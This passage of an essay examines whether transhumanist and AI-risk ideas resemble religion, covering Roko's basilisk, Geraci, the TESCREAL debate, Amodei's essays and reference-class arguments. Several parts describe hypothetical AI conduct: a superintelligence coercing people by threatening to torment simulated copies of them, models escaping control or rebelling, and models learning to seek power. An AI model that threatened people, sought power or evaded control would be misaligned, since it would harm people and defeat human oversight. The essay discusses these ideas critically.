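Beth Singler, an anthropologist then at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, observed people discussing these ideas at a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university. About 50 or 60 people came, most of them young white men. One speaker called for technology to phase out suffering and raise people's normal level of happiness from birth. When someone brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower classes content with a drug, the speaker replied that happier people would be more active and harder to dominate. Others expected humans to leave the Earth and change into something unrecognisable.

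The society wanted to find a single rule to guide all ethical decisions. Singler told some members that their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like religious talk about a deity, and they strongly denied it. She still thought they drew on religious language, perhaps without realising. But an atheist moral philosopher could pursue the same question, so this part of her evidence is weak. The expectation that technology will end suffering and death resembles apocalyptic belief much more closely.

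Singler also studied LessWrong, an online forum about rationality that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2009. In a 2016 survey of its members, 84.2% of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families without any. Most therefore grew up around some religion and could have absorbed its patterns, though so could most other people their age.

According to Geraci and Robinson, Singler argues that both the hopes and the fears come from anxiety. She adapts an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who explained many taboos as reactions to "matter out of place". In Singler's version, people become anxious when they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. She noticed this on Twitter in 2018, when people joked about Skynet in response to a company's video of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles. Her explanation doesn't depend on people having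 inherited ideas from the Book of Revelation.

### Roko's basilisk

The forum's most notorious contribution to this subject is a thought experiment that a member called Roko posted in 2010. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that people eventually build a superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible.
2. It could end an enormous amount of suffering, so every year of delay before it exists is very costly.
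3. People would have worked harder to build it if they had expected it to punish them for not helping.
4. It therefore has a reason to punish anyone who knew about it and didn't help. If they have died, it can simulate their minds and torment the copies for ever.
5. The threat can't influence people who have never heard of it, so only those who know the argument are in danger.

The name comes from the basilisk, a mythical creature that can kill with a stare, because learning about the argument is supposed to put a person at risk. Step 4 is the weakest because punishing people once the machine exists can't make it arrive any earlier, so the machine would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Roko's argument needs the further assumption that the machine would carry out a threat it never made, only because people in the past could predict that it would. The argument also depends on the assumption,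 shared by Moravec and Kurzweil, that a copy of someone's mind is that person.

Many readers noticed that Roko's basilisk resembles Pascal's wager, an argument for believing in God that The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* describes as an eternal insurance policy. Someone who believes in God loses little if God doesn't exist, but someone who doesn't believe may go to hell if God does. Both arguments multiply a small probability by a huge loss. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion days of torment, the expected loss is 1,000 days, and it seems worth giving up almost that much to avoid the risk. If the torment is endless, any probability above zero seems to justify any finite sacrifice.

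The arguments also share a weakness. One can equally imagine a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest, or a machine that punishes everyone who helped to build it, and these threats would give people a reason to do the opposite. Unlike Pascal's God, however, the basilisk can exist only if people build it, so they would be safe if they all ignored it.

Yudkowsky reacted angrily. He said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers and banned the topic for five years, which made it famous. Later writers dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or inconsequential, according to the entry *Roko's basilisk* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

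In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, Singler treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns among people who don't consider themselves religious. Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence* quotes her remark that an "explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes". The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* goes further, counting Roko as a "literal" example of formal religious belief, though it expects some readers to object.

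They would have good reason to, because the forum didn't treat the basilisk as doctrine. After one member posted the argument, the forum's founder suppressed it and said he hoped it was false, and other members joked that they had first heard it in Sunday school. The basilisk is better evidence that people can reason from secular premises to something very like hell, which suggests that a religious pattern doesn't always need a religious source.

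### Two older patterns

Geraci concentrated on Jewish and Christian texts, but similar hopes have arisen in many other places. The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, surveyed them in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), a chapter of a book that Bostrom co-edited, Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defines millennialism as the expectation that a perfect world will replace the present one after its destruction, and that a redeemer will defeat the wicked. He borrows three terms from Christian theology for different views of what people can do about it:

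- Premillennialists think that everything will get terrible before it gets better and that people can't affect the timing. They can only save as many souls as possible first.
- Amillennialists think the perfect age is already under way, through an institution such as the Church.
- Postmillennialists think that people must bring it about themselves. Some Christians campaigned against slavery and alcohol for this reason.

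Hughes finds each type outside Christianity too. He counts classical Marxists as premillennialists if they expected capitalism to collapse through its own workings. He counts Buddhists who await Maitreya, the next Buddha, among the postmillennialists. In their scriptures, people horrified by a war build a society where the average age at marriage is 500 and everyone lives for thousands of years.

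Most believers in the singularity resemble the premillennialists, because they think technology advances whatever anyone does. Kurzweil insisted that his trends had continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes also quotes Moravec's warning that an entity which can't keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this may happen to humans who stay too long on Earth. Hughes reads this as damnation for late adopters. Krüger disagrees about who is saved, because Christian salvation depends on God's judgement of a person's conduct, while the singularity would offer immortality to everyone alive. Both descriptions could be right, since Moravec's warning is about people who are slow to adapt, whatever their moral conduct.

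Hughes didn't think this pattern discredited all talk of catastrophe, and he distinguished the fear of nuclear war from the fear of a prophecy. He wanted to identify four mistakes people tend to make when everything is at stake: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism, and the messianic belief that one person or group has a unique part to play. All four lead people to neglect ordinary politics. The young Yudkowsky is a clear example of the messianic mistake. In 2000, in a passage Krüger quotes, he described his work as an effort to "save everyone, heal the planet" and solve every problem in the world.

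Krüger is more interested in how the idea developed, and he finds secular precursors as well as religious ones. Around 1700, French writers argued that progress was guaranteed because each generation learns from the last. Later in the eighteenth century, the historian Edward Gibbon wrote that progress would start slowly and then increase "with redoubled velocity". Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns therefore resembles a doctrine that people held two hundred years earlier, without evidence from computing. Krüger adds that such a doctrine is attractive because, if progress accelerates enough, the people who believe in it will live to enjoy the results.

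The second ancestor is the American idea of the frontier. From the seventeenth century, Puritan settlers saw the frontier as the edge of the moral world, and later Americans thought that God had destined them to move it west. After they had settled the continent, politicians applied the image to science. Vannevar Bush, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called his 1945 report on research policy *Science – the Endless Frontier*. Krüger sees the singularity as another frontier, a boundary that people can't see past but machines can cross into space.

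Krüger also reports a test of the suspicion that forecasters predict the great event will come just in time to save them. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT presented a comparison of her colleagues' predictions, which showed that almost all of them expected immortality to arrive when they were about 70, whatever their current age. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later studied predictions of human-level AI, not immortality, and found that most forecasters placed it 15 to 20 years ahead. This is a different pattern, because a 75-year-old who predicts human-level AI in 20 years is probably not counting on it to save him.

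### Uploading and the argument about danger

Geraci's main texts are about uploading and immortality, and the argument that superintelligence would be dangerous needs neither. The pattern fits the two sets of claims very differently:

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | The danger argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world now | Evil powers rule it | Bodies are slow and mortal | Nothing in particular |
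| Is the change certain? | Yes, God has planned it | Yes, progress requires it | No, people or machines could prevent it |
| What follows | God's perfect kingdom | A universe of minds | Possibly extinction |
| What happens to human bodies | God purifies them | People replace them | The argument doesn't say |

Some writers extend the pattern to the danger anyway. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, starts from Geraci's account of the paradise and then turns to the "doomer" scenario, in which superintelligence is a "quasi-magical entity" that outwits and destroys people. Hughes likewise treats utopian and apocalyptic expectations as the optimistic and pessimistic forms of one impulse.

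The extension loses an essential feature of ancient apocalypses, which were good news for the faithful because the destruction led to something better. Hughes acknowledges that very few movements have foretold an end with nothing after it. He thinks that idea became popular only in more secular times, and that people have kept adding possible causes since the invention of nuclear weapons. Someone who fears extinction by AI therefore has more in common with someone who feared nuclear war in 1962 than with Paul. The extension works better for people who expect either extinction or paradise, as Bostrom did.

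Early writing about superintelligence already included the hope that a machine might save humanity. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, which Krüger calls a "prophetic confession". Three years earlier, Good had imagined Russian and American machines merging into a world government that would keep the peace, under the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!", a joking reference to Marx. His argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on this hope.

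### What counts as a religion?

Geraci also calls transhumanism a religious movement, which depends on how he defines religion. He follows the historian of religions David Chidester, who defined it as negotiating "what it means to be human with respect to the superhuman and the subhuman". Transhumanists do that, but so do campaigners for animal rights, sports officials who write rules about doping, and people who draw superhero comics. Geraci puts this part of transhumanism in Chidester's category for doubtful cases, the "authentic fake", a fraudulent set of practices that still gives people meaning, community and a sense of transcendence.

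In *Transcending the Animal* (2005), the philosopher Patrick Hopkins says he thinks such broad definitions of religion are too generous. If a religion is anything people feel passionate about, we can't distinguish a Christian from a Red Sox fan. Transhumanism clearly isn't a religion if a religion requires belief in a God who rules the universe. It also isn't one if a religion has to explain the ultimate meaning of life, because even a person with a vastly improved mind "could sit around bored". Hopkins concludes that transhumanism is not a religion, though some people may use its methods for religious purposes, such as improving their minds to understand God.

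Geraci could drop the definition without weakening his argument much. Kurzweil's books resemble the Book of Revelation just as closely whatever the resemblance is called, and the label adds little beyond suggesting how seriously to take Kurzweil's books.

Most participants reject the label. The *Transhumanist FAQ* rejects it, Yudkowsky's 1999 principles sharply separated the singularity from religious ideas, and Hughes reports that most believers in the singularity respond angrily to the comparison. Others accept the comparison or joke about it. John Smart, who founded a group that studies accelerating change, often compares his own ideas with Christian ones, and in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil included a picture of himself holding a street prophet's sign.

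Scholars of religion reply that people don't always recognise their own religion. Geraci cites Ian Reader, an expert on Japan, whose acquaintances regularly assured him that Japanese religion no longer existed, although religious ideas and activities were still part of their lives. The point is fair, but Japanese religion has shrines and rituals that an observer can see, while Singler's conference had panels rather than rituals. She found something closer to a ritual in effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with LessWrong. Effective altruists can pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income for the rest of their working lives, which she compares to tithing. But the pledge is about charity in general, and people can take it without having any opinion about superintelligence.

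### Inheritance or a shared subject?

Even where transhumanism closely resembles religion, the resemblance may not be inherited. Hopkins observes that for most of history only religions talked about life after death, so people who now discuss it as engineering naturally use religious words. He admits that transhumanism is full of "religion-analogs": the singularity is like the rapture, freezing bodies is like life after death, and uploading is like heaven. But he thinks both begin from the same dissatisfaction. People learn that they are clever animals who will die, and many want to be more than that. Two groups with the same complaint are likely to imagine similar remedies, even if neither copied the other.

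Hughes's survey unintentionally supports Hopkins. If Chinese and Indian Buddhists could hope for a perfect age of very long lives without reading the Book of Revelation, so could a roboticist in Pittsburgh. Geraci would therefore need to identify features that the subject itself doesn't explain, such as the raising of the dead. Even that may not come from scripture, since Kurzweil lost his father and could want him back simply because he misses him.

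The best evidence for inheritance comes from writers who named their source. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that evolution was carrying all life towards a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. According to Krüger, the physicist Frank Tipler adopted the term in the 1980s and argued that life would survive in giant computers until the end of the universe, where it would meet God. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has called the singularity "Omega". Kurzweil's stages of history also follow Teilhard's order, from matter to life to mind, though Kurzweil doesn't say where he got them.

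Biography is less reliable evidence. Krüger advises against making much of Kurzweil's Unitarian upbringing when explaining his promise of immortality for all, because other advocates of the singularity made the same promise without that upbringing. The two seem connected because the American Universalists, who later merged with the Unitarians, had declared in 1803 that God would restore the whole human family to holiness and happiness.

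## Do the people building AI, and those warning of it, use religious language?

Kurzweil called his work a spiritual quest, and people who build AI or warn about it have kept using religious words since, though with different meanings. A rough test is whether the speaker could make the same claim without the religious word. Someone who calls a future machine "god-like" usually means that it would be very powerful and could say that instead, but someone who prays to the machine couldn't drop the religious language without changing what they mean.

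### Worship, purpose and metaphor

The engineer Anthony Levandowski, who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to worship AI. According to The MIT Press Reader, he closed it in February 2021 and donated its remaining funds, a little over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In November 2023 he announced that he was restarting it and a "couple thousand people" were joining him. He said they were worshipping things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and might guide people "in a way that normally you would call God". This is literal worship, but the membership figure is Levandowski's own, and even if it is right, the group is smaller than the number of researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

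Some ordinary users have also taken a chatbot for something divine. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) describes an analysis of 43 cases of "AI psychosis", in which conversations with AI reinforced people's delusions. Some of these people believed they were in touch with "the universe or a higher power". The same article uses religious language figuratively when it warns that companies are heading towards "god-like AI", meaning systems more capable than any human.

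Statements of purpose are harder to classify. As a teenager, Yudkowsky called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life" and a "temporary definition of Good", as quoted by Shullenberger (2026) in the Washington Post article *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*. Little of his statement remains without these phrases, so it comes close to the devotional reading. But "interim" and "temporary" suggest that he expected to replace this purpose, and believers don't usually expect to replace their God. Yudkowsky later turned against the project and now argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. Yet he seems to have kept much of the hope behind it, since *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) still lists perfect health and immortality among his ambitions for humanity.

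For at least one former transhumanist, the movement took the place of religion. The philosopher Émile Torres grew up evangelical, left the church and took up transhumanism, which filled what Torres calls "a religion-shaped hole". Torres wrote alongside some of the best-known transhumanists in the early 2010s, but is now one of the movement's harshest critics and uses the label "ardent apostate", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

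An employee of a leading AI company doubts that this explains their colleagues. "They are not building God because they miss Him," the employee writes in a passage reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026). The employee argues that people have always found meaning in intense work, and that this work happens to touch on old questions about what humans are and what comes after them. Torres and the employee could both be right about different people.

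Religious leaders have also warned about AI, and their theology is sincere. Pope Leo XIV asked everyone to "abandon the construction of yet another Tower of Babel", referring to the biblical story of people who try to build a tower to heaven. He added that the human heart is where God wishes to dwell. Newport quotes this in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley* and complains of a new Tower of Babel "built out of GPUs", the chips that run AI. An atheist could agree with Newport's complaint, because it is about arrogance.

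People in the industry also use religious words to insult each other. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that when others talk about building "this one true AI", it is almost as if "they think they're creating God or something". He was promoting his own company's AI on a podcast at the time, according to Value the Markets' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief Sam Altman's home, the investor Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", meaning people who warn about AI. Those people had overwhelmingly condemned the attack.

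### Amodei's advice, and how well he follows it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned against this kind of language twice, first among optimists and then among pessimists. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described how AI could improve the world within five to ten years if everything went right. He wrote that he had said little about this before, partly because many public figures in AI talk as if it were their mission to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see "practical technological goals in essentially religious terms".

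Amodei also wanted to avoid what he called "sci-fi" baggage. He wrote that people who discuss radical futures often bring in uploaded minds, space exploration and a general cyberpunk mood, which makes others take their claims less seriously. He objected to the unstated assumptions this tone carries about what sort of future people should want, not to the claim that such technologies are possible. The result, he thought, reads like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture". Partly to avoid this baggage, he wrote "powerful AI" instead of AGI (artificial general intelligence).

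He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is close to superintelligence, under a plainer name. But Amodei spent much of the essay on what would slow such a system down. Cells take time to grow, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and greater intelligence doesn't make chaotic systems predictable. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust," he wrote. He expected AI to help build better AI, as Good did, but thought these limits would make the effect on the world smaller than people imagine. He rejected the idea that the world would change within seconds or days.

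That part of the essay follows his own advice, but other parts don't. He took the title from a poem, and "grace" is a theological word. He suggests in passing that a future economy might run on "Whuffie points", the currency in Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*. He ends with the plot of a novel by Iain M. Banks, and admits in a footnote to breaking his own rule because few other sources offer such "expansive thought experiments". In his last lines he calls the vision "a thing of transcendent beauty". He expects many people who see it come true to be moved to tears.

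Several readers still heard religion in the essay. *Machina Deus*, a post on the blog Continuations, describes a "deep longing" under the essay's "veneer of rational argument". Value the Markets included the passage about defeating disease and poverty in its collection of religious language, though the sentences it quotes contain no religious terms. A hope of curing most diseases is not religious just because it is large, since much of medicine has similarly large hopes.

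*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how companies claim authority through stories about AGI, makes a better-aimed criticism. It objects to Amodei's remark that AI would speed humanity towards where it "was already headed", because the remark presents decisions by particular firms and investors as destiny. In that passage, Amodei is writing about progress towards the rule of law and democracy, which he expects "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". But near the start of the essay he says that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", unless the risks derail everything. The claim that nobody can stop the change was one of the better parallels Geraci drew between ancient and modern apocalypses, and Amodei, as a chief executive, is making it about his own company's product.

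Fifteen months later, Amodei turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The first of his three pieces of advice for discussing risk is to "avoid doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". Many people had thought soberly about the risks for years, he says, but in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the loudest. He says they used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In a footnote, he connects this to his earlier essay, saying that prophecies of salvation and doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons.

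Amodei's essay opens with a scene from the science fiction film *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what one question she would put to an alien civilisation. She says she would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence". The essay's title also comes from the film. Amodei titles the section on AI systems that escape control "I'm sorry, Dave", which the computer HAL says in *2001* when it refuses an order. He calls the present "a rite of passage", and ends by saying that survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul".

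Most of these phrases could be deleted without changing the argument. Amodei uses "rite of passage" to mean a dangerous period, and the five kinds of risk he lists, which include misuse by terrorists and mass unemployment, would read the same without it. Fiction enters his argument at one point, as a possible cause of harm. AI models learn from huge amounts of text, including many stories in which machines rebel, and Amodei worries that these stories could shape a model's expectations about its own behavior and so make it more likely to rebel. Whether this happens is a factual question about training, which researchers can study whatever they think of the stories.

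### Mowshowitz's objection

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought that in many ways this was a good essay, but he was angry about the word "doomerism". He called it "clearly used as a slur or at minimum an ad hominem attack". "Quasi-religious" was the same sort of move, in his view, because it lowers the standing of anyone much more worried than Amodei and protects Amodei from critics who would say the same of him. Mowshowitz added that a future with powerful AI is bound to sound like science fiction. He also thought it a bit rich to hear this from someone who had just quoted *Contact* and whose company is "literally named Anthropic". (The name is a weak point, since the word only means "relating to human beings".)

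Mowshowitz was right that Amodei names nobody. Readers therefore can't check whether the people Amodei considers less sensible said what he attributes to them, or whether they lacked evidence for it. Mowshowitz quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic of the essay, who sees this as a way to paint opponents as "crazy weirdos" while keeping deniability. The 2009 AAAI panel had separated scientists from futurists. Amodei is doing what looks a lot like boundary work between two groups who both think AI could kill everyone, with himself in the respectable group.

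Besides applying the label, Amodei answers the pessimists' argument, a version of instrumental convergence in which a model learns to seek power during training and carries that habit into the real world. He objects that this is a "vague conceptual argument" which people mistake for proof. He says it assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal and chooses its actions purely by their results, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found something more like a mixture of humanlike personalities. He still considers the danger real, because some of those personalities might be destructive.

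Mowshowitz answers with Yudkowsky's remark that a superintelligence wanting both paperclips and staples would be no safer than one wanting only paperclips. Writers use a single goal because it is easier to explain. This answers the complaint about narrowness, since a machine with a hundred goals could use extra resources for most of them. It is a weaker answer to Amodei's other point, that real models may not choose actions by calculating results at all. Mowshowitz says that a machine guided by virtues or rules would also conclude that it should gain power, which is possible but needs more support than he gives. None of this dispute is about religion, and removing the word "doomerism" from the essay would not change either side's argument.

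### The TESCREAL paper

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have made the most influential case that these ideas belong to a single faith. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL, and their paper on it followed in the journal First Monday in 2024. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism.
- Extropianism, the movement Bostrom joined online in the 1990s, whose members discussed AI, uploading and life on other planets.
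- Singularitarianism, the belief that the singularity would be good and that people should help to bring it about.
- Cosmism, which in its modern form looks forward to humans merging with technology. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel wrote that this would fulfil "most of the promises of religions".
- Rationalism, the community around LessWrong.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism, which treats improving the long-term future as a key moral priority.

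In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres asked what motivates companies to build AGI. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), they read the writings of leading figures, followed reports about money and personal connections, and used histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They concluded that the seven movements in the bundle share ancestors, members and an eschatology, or doctrine about humanity's final fate. In this doctrine, AGI brings either utopia or doom. They call these "two sides of the same coin" because the same prominent people warn of the doom and say the utopia is worth the risk.

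Torres and Gebru's main charge is eugenics, and religion comes second. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The Social Science Research Council's essay *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) links the two charges. It notes that Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wanted it to become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future", and says secular religion is what still connects eugenics to today's promoters of AI.

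The evidence for personal influence is good. Religion News Service quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's founders and some of its early backers had ties to effective altruism. The charge that fear drives the race also has some merit. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on race and AI safety, says that the threat of apocalypse has not stopped these people and instead "animates their quest to develop it first". Coxon gave nearly the same account of his colleagues at Anthropic when he resigned. But fear can drive a race without any belief about the end of the world, as it did when governments raced to build nuclear weapons because they feared each other.

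Gebru and Torres's most practical argument doesn't depend on what AI developers believe. Engineers test a product against its intended uses. A system that is supposed to do anything has no definite list of uses, so nobody can design adequate tests for it, and Gebru and Torres conclude that attempting to build one is inherently unsafe. One can dispute this, since companies do test general-purpose systems for particular dangers.

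### The essays of 2025 and 2026

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan argues that "the loudest prophets of superintelligence are those building the very systems they warn against". He thinks prophecy helps them in three ways: warning of danger makes them seem indispensable, describing a race lets them justify unlimited spending, and claiming special responsibility keeps democratic oversight away. Meanwhile, people harmed by existing systems, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm tracks, get less attention. Like Bostrom, he notes that forecasters keep predicting AGI within about twenty years, which he says justifies investment now while postponing accountability.

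O'Sullivan also compares the writing of Yudkowsky's circle to medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but cut off from real AI systems. He concedes that this abstract work had some value, because it clarified questions about control that later helped people discuss policy. Moynihan draws a more exact parallel in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He describes how late medieval theologians distinguished what God could do with unlimited power from what God had chosen to do, and thought up disturbing examples of what God could do. He sees a resemblance to the distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence.

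Geoff Shullenberger suggests that AI in particular attracts religious language because technology used to be about means, and with AI the industry turned to ultimate ends. He compares Silicon Valley to the "burned-over district", a part of New York State known for its nineteenth-century religious revivals, and the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company to a feud between splinter sects. His explanation fits Yudkowsky's teenage writings rather well, but it fits Amodei's list of bottlenecks in biology less well because that list is entirely about means.

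*What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), published in Tech Policy Press in September, is the angriest of the three essays. Maréchal had long thought the ideas too silly to argue with, but she writes that she changed her mind in 2025 because "the kooks are now in power". SpaceX's pitch to investors, for example, depends heavily on the claim that the industry is close to AGI. Her strongest point is that these beliefs escape scrutiny because polite people are embarrassed to discuss them. Politicians accept that AI will transform everything, and nobody asks about the odder beliefs she thinks lie behind that conclusion, such as uploading and a successor species. She therefore wants people to examine the beliefs rather than dismiss them.

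Maréchal describes the hoped-for machines as "omniscient and omnipotent", but Bostrom and Amodei both explicitly reject that picture. The description would fit Levandowski's church much better.

These essayists also disagree about whether the talk of saving humanity is sincere. O'Sullivan says it is "really" about profit. His best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Employees who had joined a mission to protect humanity threatened to leave unless he came back, Microsoft offered to hire them, and the board lost. Maréchal thinks the billionaires are sincere and finds that more frightening. A cynical sales pitch and a cult are different explanations, even though a person can believe in a cause and make money from it. Evidence that executives drop their principles when money is at stake supports the first explanation and counts against the second.

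### Does one faith include both sides?

Critics of AI often treat the people who warn about it and the people who promote it as followers of the same religion. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, says that "the historical logic is the same" whether the promised end is abundance or extinction, and calls Amodei and Altman prophets. He quotes Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who finds it silly that AI must either make everyone immortal or kill everyone, with "nothing in between". But Gilman also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and prophets of a last judgment do not usually assign it a probability. Amodei's essay on risk also has a whole section on economic disruption, an outcome between immortality and extinction.

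The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan made the fullest reply to Torres. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* argues that the acronym usefully identifies assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon get very strange, but that Torres mistakes these shared assumptions for a shared creed. Brennan compares this mistake to that of a medieval peasant who visits the United States, notices that Republicans and Democrats agree about elections and free speech, and concludes that they belong to one party. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

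The discourse analysis *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds a "quasi-religious faith" in technology among AI executives, but it also notes that longtermism can lead people either to criticise AI as an existential risk or to insist that humanity's future requires AGI.

Torres answers that these are family disputes, and that both sides want to colonise space and build a vast civilisation there. Brennan partly agrees, joking that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran". But this answer makes the theory very hard to test, because if agreement shows a common faith and bitter disagreement shows rival denominations, it isn't clear what would count against it. Torres also includes effective accelerationism, a movement for rapid, unregulated AI development, though it has no letter in the acronym and arose partly to mock effective altruism. The philosopher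 Seth Lazar complains that the whole framework is "highly polemical" and ignores strands of AI's history that don't fit. Torres replies that there is good reason to be upset.

Torres's own views are a further problem for the classification. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Andreessen's. Torres also told Religion News Service that any attempt to build the techno-utopia would end in human extinction. If predicting that AI could end humanity were enough to make someone a member of the faith, Torres would count as a member despite being its best-known apostate.

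## Does resembling a religion or a film make the argument weaker?

In 1932, Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which airmen drop atomic bombs on cities. The next year, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He eventually assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and later explained that he knew what the idea would mean because he had read Wells. Szilard's fear could be traced to a work of fiction, but it was still justified because atomic bombs turned out to work.

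The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim only because of its origin. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* introduces Vinge's 1993 essay by noting that he was a computer scientist and also an acclaimed science fiction writer, and adds, "That last part is important." His fiction writing is important for explaining why he wrote as he did, but it has no bearing on whether machines can design better machines.

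A belief's origins matter when it has no other support. Someone who expects machines to rebel only because of *The Terminator* has no good reason to expect it, since the film is fiction. The novelist Charles Stross traced transhumanism back to Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Christian thinker who wanted science to raise the dead. In *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader replied that this ancestry is relevant only if modern transhumanists share Fedorov's mistaken beliefs. That seems right, so a critic who points out the ancestry also has to identify a mistaken belief that transhumanists still hold.

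People's motives for believing an argument don't make it weaker either. Diane Proudfoot, in her chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), suggests that the singularity works as a therapy for the fear of death. She adds in a note that this doesn't falsify the hypothesis, any more than it falsifies the claims of religion.

### The record of failed prophecies

A better objection is that the resemblance is evidence against the argument. In an essay for CenSAMM, a centre that studies apocalyptic movements, Geraci points out that "no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true" and asks why anyone should believe the latest ones. He concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil base their predictions on something better than a dream, because people can measure progress in hardware and software. But he says their charts don't account for surprises, economics and limited resources,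 and in 2018 he thought the future Moravec predicted looked little closer than it had in the 1980s.

An essay from the Social Science Research Council goes further, concluding from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This is the genetic fallacy again, because a warning can express an ancient anxiety and still be correct.

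Geraci's own point is about a reference class, the set of past cases people use to judge how likely a new claim is to be true. A couple who expect to renovate their kitchen in six weeks could make a better estimate by asking how long their neighbours' kitchens took. Forecasters call this the outside view, and Robin Hanson has long recommended it. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion, Hanson compared AI with the jumps in economic growth that came with farming and industry. Contributors to LessWrong later argued that the singularity belongs in the same class as failed expectations of a new world. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other, as kitchens do, and that people were using it to end conversations.

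It is difficult to judge a claim by the record of similar claims because one claim belongs to many classes. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, something that has happened *s* times in *n* trials has a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of happening next time. Suppose, with invented counts, that 100 prophecies of the end have all failed. The next one then has a chance of 1 in 102, or about 1%. Suppose also that 15 of 20 predictions that a machine would one day outdo humans at some task have come true. The next such prediction then has a chance of 16 in 22, or about 73%. "Machines will surpass people at everything, and this will be a catastrophe" fits partly into both classes, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

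Refusing to use any reference class isn't a good answer either. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) say that sceptics have weak grounds for using the past to predict the future of AI. But they also describe AI's progress as exponential, which is also a pattern from the past.

Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. As long as people exist to keep the record, it can contain only failures, so it tells us less than it seems to about how likely extinction is. It is still some evidence about the predictors, most of whom had no method that would have given a different answer if the world had been safe. This reasoning doesn't apply to promises of paradise, because people would have noticed if one had come true.

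Forecasts of when AI will arrive also have a poor record. *In the Year 9595* (Shermer, 2012) predicted that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be". The joke is fair, and it is a good reason to distrust the next predicted date. But as a forecast it has the same fault as the ones it mocks, because it offers no premise that anyone could check.

### How much should a resemblance count?

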